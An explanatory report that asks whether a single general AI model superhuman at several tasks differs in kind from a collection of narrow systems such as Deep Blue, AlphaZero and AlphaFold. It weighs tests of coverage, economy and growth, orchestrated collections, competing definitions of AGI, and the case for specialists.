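# Whether one AI model superhuman at several tasks differs in kind from a collection of narrow systems

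## Background: narrow systems, general models and the argument from precedent

A narrow system is a machine or program that does one task, or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. A general model is one trained network that does many unlike tasks. Today that usually means a large language model, which may translate a letter, write a program and check a proof in a single conversation. For decades, every machine that surpassed the best people at a task was a narrow system. Since 2025, single general models have surpassed the best people at several tasks at once, and researchers disagree about how much that changes. Some think it repeats the precedent of narrow systems, one domain at a time. Others think that skills inside one network strengthen each other and combine, so the network can do things that a collection of separate systems, each with one of those skills, could not.

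### Three superhuman machines

A system is superhuman at a task when it outperforms the best human experts under stated conditions. Those conditions include which tools the experts may use, since a chess program's advantage over a grandmaster shrinks or vanishes if the grandmaster may consult the same program. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, leave open whether the humans in such comparisons should have tools.

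Their framework, which several later works borrow, measures performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance. The performance levels run from "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) through "expert" (90th) and "exceptional" (99th) to "superhuman" (better than every human). A narrow system has a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system can therefore rank highest on one measure and lowest on the other.

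A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person. As Salim (2024) puts it in *What is AI superintelligence?*, it does so by following explicitly programmed rules. Morris and colleagues classify calculator software as "no AI". So superhuman performance at a task need not involve learning, or anything that most people would call intelligence.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, by 3½ points to 2½. Its engineers had designed a chip to recognise chess patterns and assign values to them, and the computer could search up to 200 million positions a second, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*. Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue "exceptional", one step short of superhuman, and a one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that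 it was superhuman. Later engines are clearly superhuman. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compares the best engine's 2024 rating of 3643 with the highest human rating ever reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the usual rating formula, that gap gives the engine an expected score of 98.8% of the points. The percentage is rough because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents, but nobody doubts that the engine is stronger.

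DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from data to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that researchers had previously either simulated the physics or compared related proteins across evolution, and that both approaches fell far short of the accuracy of laboratory measurement. In 2020 DeepMind entered a new version in CASP14, a blind test in which teams predict structures without seeing the experimental answers. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that, across 96 targets, the typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a chemical bond. Morris and colleagues call this superhuman because no scientist can do the same from the sequence. AlphaFold is also often cited as an example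 of the benefits of specialisation.

### AlphaZero: a general method that produced narrow systems

AlphaZero needs careful treatment because people often cite it as an early general system. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a single learning method that, given only the rules of each game, reached superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues noted that earlier chess programs needed a great deal of human work to adapt to another problem.

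The method trains a neural network, which is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead and arrives at better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program plays against itself until the game ends with a result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then nudges the weights $\theta$ in whatever direction reduces

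$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search found, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. This kind of learning, from a signal of success or failure, is called reinforcement learning.

AlphaZero's chess network overtook Stockfish, then the leading engine, after four hours of training, and its shogi network overtook the champion program Elmo in under two hours. In 100-game matches at one minute a move, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

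Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, starting each from random weights. They also designed each network's input and output layers by hand to fit the game's board and moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, concludes that a network trained on shogi or chess cannot play Go well. The claim that AlphaZero is superhuman at three games is therefore true of the method and of the three networks taken together, but not of any single network. In this report's terms, AlphaZero is a collection, meaning several systems with separate weights, even though the same method produced them all.

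### How developers make a general model

Like AlphaZero, a language model starts as a network with random weights, but developers then train it on an enormous body of text, and often images and other data. They have it predict the next small piece of each document, and they adjust the weights whenever the prediction is off. The documents include chess commentary, chemistry papers, court judgments and computer code, and training on all of them adjusts the same weights. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has not been trained for particular jobs.

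*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes the current approach as pretraining a large base model, then adding post-training and extra computation while the model is in use. Reinforcement learning is a central part of post-training. The model attempts problems for which a program can check success, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, on the same principle as with the game result $z$ above. In the simplest version, though, training on mathematics and training on code change the same set of weights, which pretraining had already trained on both subjects.

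When a network processes an input, its weights produce patterns of internal activity. A representation is a pattern that encodes some feature of the input or task. For example, a network might have one for "this sentence is in French" or "this quantity is decreasing". The network forms its representations anew for each input, using the same weights.

The other term is context, which is the text and other material the model has in front of it while it works, including the user's question, any documents or search results, and the model's own working so far. Each piece the model writes is added to the context, and the next piece depends on all of it. Context doesn't change the weights, but it can change what the model is able to do. Genewein and colleagues describe useful data in the context as a very potent way to raise a model's general capabilities.

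So in a general model, one skill might affect another in the model's internal activity or in its context. AlphaZero's chess and Go networks shared neither internal activity nor context.

Some definitions of generality do not distinguish one model from a collection of specialists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines general-purpose AI as systems that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide range of tasks. The second half of that definition would include a base model that a company copies ten times and turns into ten specialists. Those specialists would come from the same model but have separate weights, so a comparison between one model and many systems should count them as a collection. In the stricter sense, a general model performs many tasks with one set of weights.

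### Strengths and failures in late 2026

Genewein and colleagues write that current models are "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)" to match a typical person across most cognitive work. Their examples of what the strongest models can do, at considerable expense, include producing proofs on long-open mathematical questions, translating a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take control of the machine. The AI also confirmed the Linux flaws and drafted repairs.

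Some of these feats are superhuman mainly in speed and volume. A good team of programmers could translate the software too, but would need much longer. The list also draws on several developers' models, so it does not by itself show that any single model is superhuman at everything on it. But most of the models behind such results are general, and the same developers sell general models that do mathematics, programming and security work, so one model superhuman at several tasks is no longer hypothetical.

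The same models fail at things that people find easy. To measure this, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* on 544 questions that need no expertise. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

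On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8%, with the best at 92.4% and the worst at 80.5%. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that gets each of four independent questions right 97% of the time gets all four right only 89% of the time. When one success in several chances was enough, the same five models scored 100%, so they could solve every family of questions but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between this score and the consistency score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

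Kelly and colleagues required each seed question to produce at least one error, in four tries, from at least one of five models available in the first half of 2026. The exam therefore overstates how often a model would fail on easy questions drawn at random. It is better evidence of where models fail, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning time helped far less on visual questions than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 short visual questions that ordinary people answer reliably. These covered seven kinds of task, from reading text in images to tracking objects, and the models again showed consistent weaknesses.

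This uneven profile gives some support to those who expect improvement in one skill not to spread to others. Learning to prove theorems evidently does not give a model a dependable ability to count mugs. However, the exam tested single elementary abilities by design, so its scores do not show what happens when a problem requires two things a model already does well.

### The two arguments

The precedent argument can now be put in premises.

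1. Machines have long been superhuman at single tasks.
2. Each such machine's ability stayed within its task.
3. A model that is superhuman at *n* tasks is *n* cases of the same thing.
4. So we should expect *n* confined abilities, and nothing further from having them in one model.

The calculator and AlphaFold are enough to support the first premise. For the second, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the example of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which is superhuman at Go but not even competent at anything else. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes this confinement part of its definition of narrow AI, as AI that lacks general intelligence or the ability to transfer learning. The second premise is then true of narrow systems by definition, so it provides no evidence about a system that is not narrow.

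The closest published argument to this one is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which cites arithmetic, chess, Go, shogi and protein structure as a "proof of concept" that human ability sets no ceiling for machines. The paper also notes that AI systems are becoming more general, and predicts superhuman ability on an increasingly large number of tasks. This covers the first premise and the idea that machines will surpass humans at one task after another. It does not cover the fourth line, because the paper does not claim that the abilities will remain confined. Someone could therefore accept the whole paper and still reject the precedent argument.

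The combination argument runs as follows.

1. The skills of a general model share its weights and, at least in part, its representations.
2. Because of this sharing, training in one skill can improve another.
3. The model can join skills that it learned separately, within one context, to solve a problem that neither skill would solve alone.
4. Some valuable tasks need this joining, and separate systems that pass messages to one another do not supply it as well.
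5. So one model superhuman at *n* tasks can do things that *n* narrow systems cannot.

These premises depend on one another less than they appear to. The first could be true and the second false, since sharing can hurt as well as help when training on one task overwrites what another task depends on. The third might hold even if two skills had no representations in common, because the model could write down the result of one and then apply the other to it. That possibility poses a problem for the fourth premise. If skills can be combined through written intermediate results alone, then a chemistry system and a programming system could exchange the same notes, perhaps through an orchestrator, a component that splits a task, sends out the parts and joins the results. For the argument to work, having both skills in one model must give some advantage while the notes are being written and read.

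The two arguments differ over the third premise of the precedent argument, that *n* superhuman skills in one model are just *n* cases of narrow superhuman performance. This is trivially true in the sense that a model superhuman at *n* tasks is superhuman at each of them, but the conclusion also requires that whatever confined the older systems confines each skill of a general model. The older systems were confined for fairly specific reasons. Deep Blue's chips evaluated only chess positions. AlphaZero's chess network could not take in a Go board and shared no weights with the network that did. A general model receives every task through its context and processes it with one set of weights, so those particular causes are absent. Their absence does not prove that the skills interact, since they could be as independent within the network as AlphaZero's chess and Go were.

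## What would make the difference one of kind

Even if the skills in a general model affect one another, the model might differ from a collection of narrow systems only in degree. The difference would be one of kind if the interaction let the model do work that no collection could do, but not if it only cut training costs by a tenth. Three tests, for coverage, economy and growth, help to distinguish such cases. Each compares one model with a collection that has the same *n* skills at the same level.

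### Coverage, economy and growth

A model passes the coverage test if it can do some task that the collection cannot. Suppose a company has patented a drug, and a rival argues that a recipe published forty years earlier already produced the same compound. The court needs law to know what an earlier publication must contain to defeat a patent, and chemistry to know what the recipe makes. The collection can handle the dispute if a legal system only has to query a chemistry system about whether the recipe yields the compound. In a harder dispute, the law determines which impurities matter and the chemistry determines which legal arguments are available, so framing the questions requires some knowledge of both subjects.

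Work whose tasks are hard to separate is probably common. Tom Davidson, who studied the pace of automation for the funder Open Philanthropy, observes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that the tasks in a job depend on one another in messy ways, and that firms organise the work around one person who has the full context. Firms can reorganise so that a machine takes over part of the work, but this typically takes decades.

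The coverage test needs a fixed list of skills, because otherwise the collection can never fail it. Its owner could always train another specialist for chemical patent disputes, or for whatever mixture of skills came up next. This could take a great many specialists, since twenty skills make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and about a million combinations of all sizes. The test also needs a fixed limit on time and computing, or the owner could have the collection build a general model and then use that. Genewein and colleagues face the same loophole when they define superintelligence by comparison with people, who could in principle match any machine by inventing it first. They close it by limiting the human side to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

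A model passes the economy test if it does the same tasks as the collection with far less training, computing or design work. For a single skill, a narrow system can need much less computation. The physicist Anthony Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of 2023. At that ratio, a model of GPT-4's size would have to replace more than 100,000 systems of AlphaFold's size to save computation. A general model may, however, need less design work. DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaFold's network specifically for proteins, and Aguirre, who favours modular systems, concedes that they might take more engineering effort than one large network.

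Growth concerns the price of the next skill. A model passes this test if new skills get cheaper for it as it gains old ones, while a collection goes on paying the same price each time. Growth is easy to confuse with economy, and some invented prices show the difference. Let each narrow system cost 1 unit, so that a collection with *n* skills costs *n*. If a general model pays 1 for its first skill and a tenth for every later one, the collection costs about 9 times as much at 100 skills, and the ratio never passes 10 however many skills they add. But if the model's *k*-th skill costs 1/*k*, its total is

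$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58 ,$$

and the collection costs 19 times as much at 100 skills and about 1,000 times as much at 10,000.

A tenfold saving from using one model is a difference of degree, since a richer developer or a few years of better chips can make it up. If the ratio between the cost of the collection and the cost of the single model keeps growing, the difference is harder to describe that way, because eventually nobody can afford the collection, and the single model then covers tasks that the collection can't. Similarly, a table listing the best move in every chess position would play perfectly, and it fails as a chess program only because no computer could hold it. Coverage therefore gives the clearest difference in kind. A growing cost advantage also gives one if the cost of adding a new skill keeps falling, but only a large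 difference of degree if that cost eventually levels off.

None of the tests requires a sudden jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) makes the same point about emergence, the appearance of new properties in a system with many parts. Physicists can describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules, and that description is new whether or not anything happened abruptly. Jumps in test scores can also mislead. On three-digit addition, a language model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Later work found that some jumps like this become steady improvement when the scoring gives partial credit, though other researchers dispute how widely this holds.

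### From separate programs to one network

Several arrangements lie between a set of unrelated programs and a single network, and they do differently on the three tests.

A collection of unconnected programs can do only the tasks that each program can do separately. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even if its camera could see the board, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. The person using the programs has to combine them, and that person's contribution is easy to overlook. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, recalls a 1998 event in which chess players competed with computers at their side. Garry Kasparov had beaten one opponent 4–0 in ordinary play a month earlier, but when each of them had a machine to handle tactics, they drew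 3–3. A person with a narrow program is a strong combination, but the person supplies whatever the program can't do. A fair test therefore gives a person to both the collection and the general model, or to neither.

The next arrangement adds a router, a component that reads each request and forwards it to one program. To the user, the system may look like a single assistant that does everything. It can still do only what the individual programs can do, because each request goes to just one of them. Adding a new skill takes as much work as before, plus a small update to the router. This arrangement fails on the patent dispute, because the router has to send it to either the legal program or the chemistry program.

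With an orchestrator, the collection can attempt the dispute, because the orchestrator can question both specialists and follow up on their answers. If coverage jumps anywhere along this range, the jump plausibly starts here, before all the skills are in one network. That makes it important to know what the orchestrator is.

Specialists trained from one base model complicate the economy test. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a base model costs 100 and turning a copy into a specialist costs 1. Ten specialists from a common base then cost 110, against 1,010 for ten that each start from nothing. One network trained further in all ten subjects would also cost about 110. Nearly all the saving comes from sharing the broad training, and a developer keeps that saving after splitting the model into ten. So even if general models are cheap per skill, that is not evidence that the skills need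 to stay together. The growth test better distinguishes one network from a set of specialists. When the chemistry specialist learns something new, the legal specialist's weights do not change, and an eleventh specialist starts from the base model without anything the other ten learned.

In one network, training in a new subject changes weights that the older skills also use. That could make the eleventh skill take less training than the tenth, or it could damage the other ten. Running many copies of the network doesn't turn it into a collection in this report's sense, since all the copies have the same weights. Genewein and colleagues note that identical copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments from each copy's experience and applying the result to all of them.

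### A general orchestrator

Defenders of the combination argument can reply that a component able to divide up any problem is itself a general system, so the orchestrated collection brings back the generality it was meant to replace. The patent dispute supports this reply, because the orchestrator has to identify which chemical facts bear on the law before it can query the chemistry system about the right impurity, and identifying them is already part of solving the case.

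Aguirre's proposal illustrates the difficulty. In *Keep the Future Human*, he recommends composite systems in which no component comes close to matching top human experts across nearly all cognitive work, and only the whole is both general and highly capable. He credits the idea to earlier modular designs such as Eric Drexler's AI services. He thinks present general models can already run such a system, in that they can work out what a task requires. His table of terms in the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes "Tool AI", the kind he wants, as a combination of narrow AI, guaranteed control and general-purpose AI at around the level of an ordinary person, so one of the parts is itself a general model.

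The objection therefore works against the view that narrow systems add up to a general one unaided, but it doesn't show that *superhuman* skills have to share a network. A hospital director can coordinate surgeons without being able to operate, and an orchestrator of ordinary ability might similarly get superhuman work out of superhuman specialists. Whether it can depends on how much it must know about a specialty to ask good questions and recognise a bad answer, and that amount may well rise with the standard of the work. Driving, for example, seems narrow, and Aguirre observes that fairly small systems do it fairly reliably, but he thinks the reliability people want from a car requires extensive knowledge of the world.

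The orchestrator could also be much simpler than a general model, such as a fixed sequence of steps written by an engineer: "extract the compound from the claim, query the chemistry system, pass the result to the legal system". The engineer then supplies the generality, and the collection handles only the disputes the engineer foresaw. At the other extreme, an orchestrator might match every specialist at its own subject, which would make the specialists unnecessary.

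Experimenters can test where a given system falls between these extremes by running the orchestrator alone on a set of joint tasks, then with its specialists, and then replacing it with a much weaker orchestrator that uses the same specialists. If the original orchestrator does as well alone, the system is really a general model, and the specialists add nothing on those tasks. If the weaker orchestrator does nearly as well as the strong one, the system's performance comes mostly from the specialists, and putting their skills in one network would add little on those tasks.

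### Doing more with less

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success at tasks, from intelligence, which they identify with something like economy. Intelligence does "more with less" by explaining ever more phenomena with a modest set of ideas. Their example is the inverse square law, by which an effect weakens with the square of the distance from its source. Physicists use it, with small changes, for gravity, electrostatics, acoustics and electromagnetism. A calculator also contains efficient methods, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one into a new ability. A gifted mathematician, they write, is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators" and usually calculates rather poorly.

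They think language models show capability at best. They add that many of the models' abilities will probably exceed people's, just as calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for over a century. This is very close to the precedent argument, and they put it more directly than *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does.

As part of their case, Krakauer and colleagues point out that developers have trained the models against one benchmark after another, that the models use a great deal of energy, and that researchers at Anthropic who traced the computation inside one found massive complexity behind even simple answers. They also cite an experiment in which people and monkeys learned two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols. Through trial and error, both species formed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that encoded which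 set was in force. People could also form that pattern within minutes of hearing an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model.

The standard Krakauer and colleagues set combines two things that the tests above keep separate. Using few ideas and little energy per problem is a matter of economy, while being able to modify a method easily for a new purpose is closer to growth. A network could do badly on economy because it was very expensive to train, yet still pick up a new task from one paragraph of instructions. Language models routinely take up tasks from written instructions, with no change to their weights. Krakauer and colleagues would want more than that, because they hold that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the network has found a compact way of representing the task. For the same reason, proofs of long-open mathematical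 questions do not refute them. A proof that took an enormous amount of computation could still be what they call "more with more".

Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, replies that most human thinking would fail this standard too. His main evidence is a set of experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980. Participants had to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had first read about a general who captures a fortress by dividing his army among several mined roads that only small groups could cross safely. In the experiment that presented the story as part of a memory task, 3 of 15 people found the solution, and perhaps only one of those had noticed the analogy unprompted.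 In another experiment without hints, 35% to 43% succeeded. When the experimenters told people to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% gave a complete or partial solution in another.

Kilov argues that expertise is just as narrow. One study found no relation between surgeons' scores on a simulator of keyhole surgery and their years of practice or the number of keyhole operations they had done. Only earlier practice on that simulator predicted the scores. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expert bridge players struggled more than novices when researchers changed the rules arbitrarily, and expert accountants struggled more than novices to apply a new tax law. Kilov concludes that experts mostly do "more with more", having stored so many patterns that their skill looks flexible. He says that if we call that intelligence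 in people, we should also call an "archipelago of experts" intelligent, meaning a system of perhaps millions of specialised modules with no shared representations and only tenuous links.

This is a fairly strong argument about the word "intelligence", since Krakauer and colleagues cannot easily require machines to do what 12 of 15 people failed to do. But the experiments don't show that accumulating narrow skills is enough to do what a general model might do.

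In the tumour experiments, most people failed to notice that the story was relevant, but they could usually apply it once somebody told them. (The comparison is rough, because the figures come from separate experiments, and 3 of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%.) So a person can hold two ideas without connecting them, which weakens the inference that a model will combine its skills because they share weights. The result is an equal problem for an archipelago, because the experimenter who gave the hint knew both the story and the problem. If the fortress is on one island and the tumour on another, some component still has to connect them, and Kilov's tenuous links do not obviously include such a component.

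The studies of experts also measured how well people did a new task straight away, whereas the growth test concerns how hard the new task is to learn. Radiologists may be no better than other people at finding Waldo and still learn to read a new type of scan much sooner than a beginner would. The results that Kilov cites on surgeons and radiologists don't settle whether they do. People with narrow expertise keep a general ability to acquire more of it, but in an archipelago of narrow systems, somebody has to build a new system for each new task.

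Kilov concedes that the inverse square law and similar unifications are real examples of transfer across subjects. He suggests that scientists who make several such discoveries may just be the lucky few among thousands who try. He compares them to people in a crowd of ten thousand who each toss a coin twenty times, and writes that about ten of them will get fifteen or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which if anything helps his point. But even if luck explains who makes these discoveries and how often, the discoveries are still just as useful, and a system that can never make them lacks something that people occasionally have.

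Kilov's evidence shows that people are poor at transferring skills between tasks, and that broad transfer is too strict a requirement for intelligence. It doesn't show whether a collection can cover the same tasks as one model or add new skills as easily. Kilov thinks that today's language models already work as large stores of specialised patterns. Krakauer and colleagues suspect much the same, but they disagree with him about whether to call this intelligence. If they are all right about the models, a single network may in effect be a collection of narrow systems, which researchers can investigate by examining how it works inside.

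### Strange intelligence and the single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to weight them. They write that one formula might give a system an overall score of 3.56, while another equally plausible formula would give it a very different score. They therefore reject the common picture of a line running from narrow AI, through human-level general intelligence, to superintelligence, on which a difference in kind might just be a point. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, in combinations that rarely occur in humans.

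Genewein and colleagues do use a single scale, at least as a guide. They take it from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi} .$$

The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected success in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so simple environments count for more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint applies to these weights, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The formula also depends only on what the agent does, so it can't distinguish a single network from an orchestrated collection that always acts the same way.

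The coverage test doesn't need a scale if it compares lists of tasks. If one model can do everything on the collection's list and more, it has wider coverage however the tasks are weighted. Often, though, each can do something the other can't. A general model might win the patent case but lose to the chess engine, so deciding which has wider coverage requires deciding how much chess matters. Claims about a difference in kind should therefore name the tasks. For the same reason, models' miscounting of steaming coffee mugs in *Humanity's First Exam* is limited evidence about their broader ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against ruling out broad ability because of one bizarre failure, or inferring it from a high score on something like an IQ test.

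Narrow and general systems can differ in kind even though there is no sharp break between them, just as a river differs from the sea although no exact point separates them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who gives a more useful marker than any threshold. She says that general intelligences "integrate material across perceptual and topical domains" and respond flexibly to new situations, unlike chess and Go programs, whose ability is calculator-like. The patent dispute requires roughly this kind of integration. Schneider also mentions agents made of collections of chatbots, so in her view the integration need not happen inside one network.

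*Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, argues that the important difference is whether a system combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre thinks the gravest risks come from systems that have all three to a high degree. AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow, a small language model is general but weak, and an auction-bidding bot acts on its own but can do little besides bid. He would hold developers strictly liable for systems that combine all three, so that they pay for harm even if no one proves fault, and would apply lighter rules to systems that demonstrably lack one. He admits that the properties are hard to separate, since greatly increasing one tends to increase the others.

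On this view, putting superhuman skills in separate networks would not by itself make a system safe. An orchestrated collection that was general and superhuman and acted without supervision would still have all three of Aguirre's properties. Aguirre prefers composites because people can monitor how the parts work together, which requires the parts to exchange messages that people can follow. He notes that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in ways that are harder for people to understand, but says human understanding should take priority.

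### Definitions that take sides

Whether a collection of systems meets an AI milestone often depends on a clause in the definition that readers may miss. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a separate category for collections, called collective superintelligence. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines this as many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom also describes a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, he thinks the collective form is especially good at tasks that divide into parts. The summary also says he thinks the forms differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others.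 In the terms used above, he expects the forms to differ in coverage on a short deadline but not on a long one.

Bostrom also distinguishes narrow from general systems in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. He grants that software will keep overtaking people at one specific task after another, but says that further, profound issues arise only with machines general enough to replace people at every kind of task. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom they also quote, saw a collection as a route to general intelligence. In 2005 he expected narrow AI to become gradually less narrow, partly because developers would combine several methods in complex architectures.

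Davidson counts either form as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He adds that it "could be many AI systems working together, or one unified system". That suits his purpose of forecasting economic effects, since an employer cares whether the work gets done, not how many networks do it. In the same essay, he uses economic history to give the precedent argument some support. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, by methods that came nowhere near automating all of them. AI might likewise automate a fifth of today's cognitive tasks and then stall.

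The forecasting site Metaculus takes the opposite side. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires one unified system to meet every criterion. Metaculus explains "unified" partly by behaviour. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a question-and-answer task, or to report its progress while it assembles a model. It must also not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". An orchestrator that kept a record of its specialists' work could meet the behavioural requirement by giving a fluent progress report, but its construction would still disqualify it. The wording does not exclude one network merely because its developers trained it on many tasks.

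Genewein and colleagues deliberately avoid the issue. They exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo from superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one domain, but they allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of interacting instances. They set the threshold above the best that large groups of experts could do so that they don't have to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre describes full AGI by asking readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of wrapped into one. He also requires it to acquire new skills and apply its abilities in new domains.

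Two forecasters could agree on everything AI will be able to do by 2030 and still give very different dates for AGI, because they define it differently. For example, a company might have 5,000 specialist AI systems and an orchestrator that together do every cognitive job as well as professionals do, but that learn a new job only when engineers build another specialist. This combined system would be AGI by Davidson's definition for as long as no new jobs appear. It would not meet Aguirre's definition, because it cannot acquire skills for itself, or Metaculus's clause, because engineers built it from separate specialists.

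## Whether a specialist always beats a generalist at its own task

The coverage, economy and growth tests compare one model with a collection whose skills are equally good. But the collection would have better skills if a system built for one task always did that task better than a general model could. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue for something close to this claim about specialists.

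### The case for building specialists

Proponents of specialists start from limited resources. A developer who spends a fixed supply of energy on a few tasks can do more for each than one who spreads it over many, and if the list of tasks is endless, each task's share shrinks towards zero. Proponents also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which they take to mean that no single learning method works best on every problem. A method does well by making assumptions that fit its target, so they expect one that fits proteins closely to beat one that has to fit everything. They add that tasks trained together can compete for a network's capacity or push its weights in conflicting directions, which causes negative transfer, where learning one task worsens performance on another.

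Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example, since its large gains came from a design and training process aimed at one scientific problem. They conclude that a system that has to fold laundry as well as predict protein structures probably won't match a protein specialist at predicting structures. For work such as science and medicine, they want developers to build the strongest specialists they can and, where a job needs several, to design how they work together.

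They allow one exception, for a general system that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each input through only some of its weights. This makes the claim hard to refute, because if one network matched AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and could also fold laundry, they could reply that part of it had become a protein specialist. Test scores can show only whether a separately built specialist beats a general model, regardless of how the general model works internally.

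The argument from resources is correct for an endless list of tasks, but no developer trains on one. For a finite list, the result depends on how much the effort spent on one task helps with the others. Suppose a developer divides a budget $B$ evenly among $n$ tasks, and a fraction $s$ of the effort on each task is just as useful for every other task. Each task then benefits from

$$\frac{B}{n} + s\,(n-1)\,\frac{B}{n} = B\left(s + \frac{1-s}{n}\right).$$

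If a generalist divides its budget equally among twenty tasks and nothing carries over between them, each task gets a twentieth of the budget. If half of the effort on each task carries over to the others, each gets the equivalent of 0.525 of the budget, and this share stays above half however many tasks are added. A specialist with the same budget spends all of it on one task, so it stays ahead. In this simplified picture, a generalist can overtake the specialist in two ways. Its developer can spend more, or effort on other tasks can be worth more than further effort on the same one, which would be an advantage of breadth itself. The latter might happen once a specialist has used up the good training data in its subject.

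### What the No Free Lunch theorem covers

David Wolpert proved the first No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s. As Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states them, all learning methods perform equally well under a uniform distribution over problems, meaning that every possible problem counts the same. For any two methods $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ and any training data $d$,

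$$\mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, \mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, \mathcal{B}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the error on cases outside the training data, under certain common ways of measuring error.

To see why, suppose there are four possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no. Sixteen rules could link inputs to answers. Once the training data give three of the answers, two rules remain, and they disagree about the fourth input. Any prediction for it is right under one rule and wrong under the other. If both rules are equally likely, every method has a 50% chance of being right, including one that predicts the opposite of the pattern in the data.

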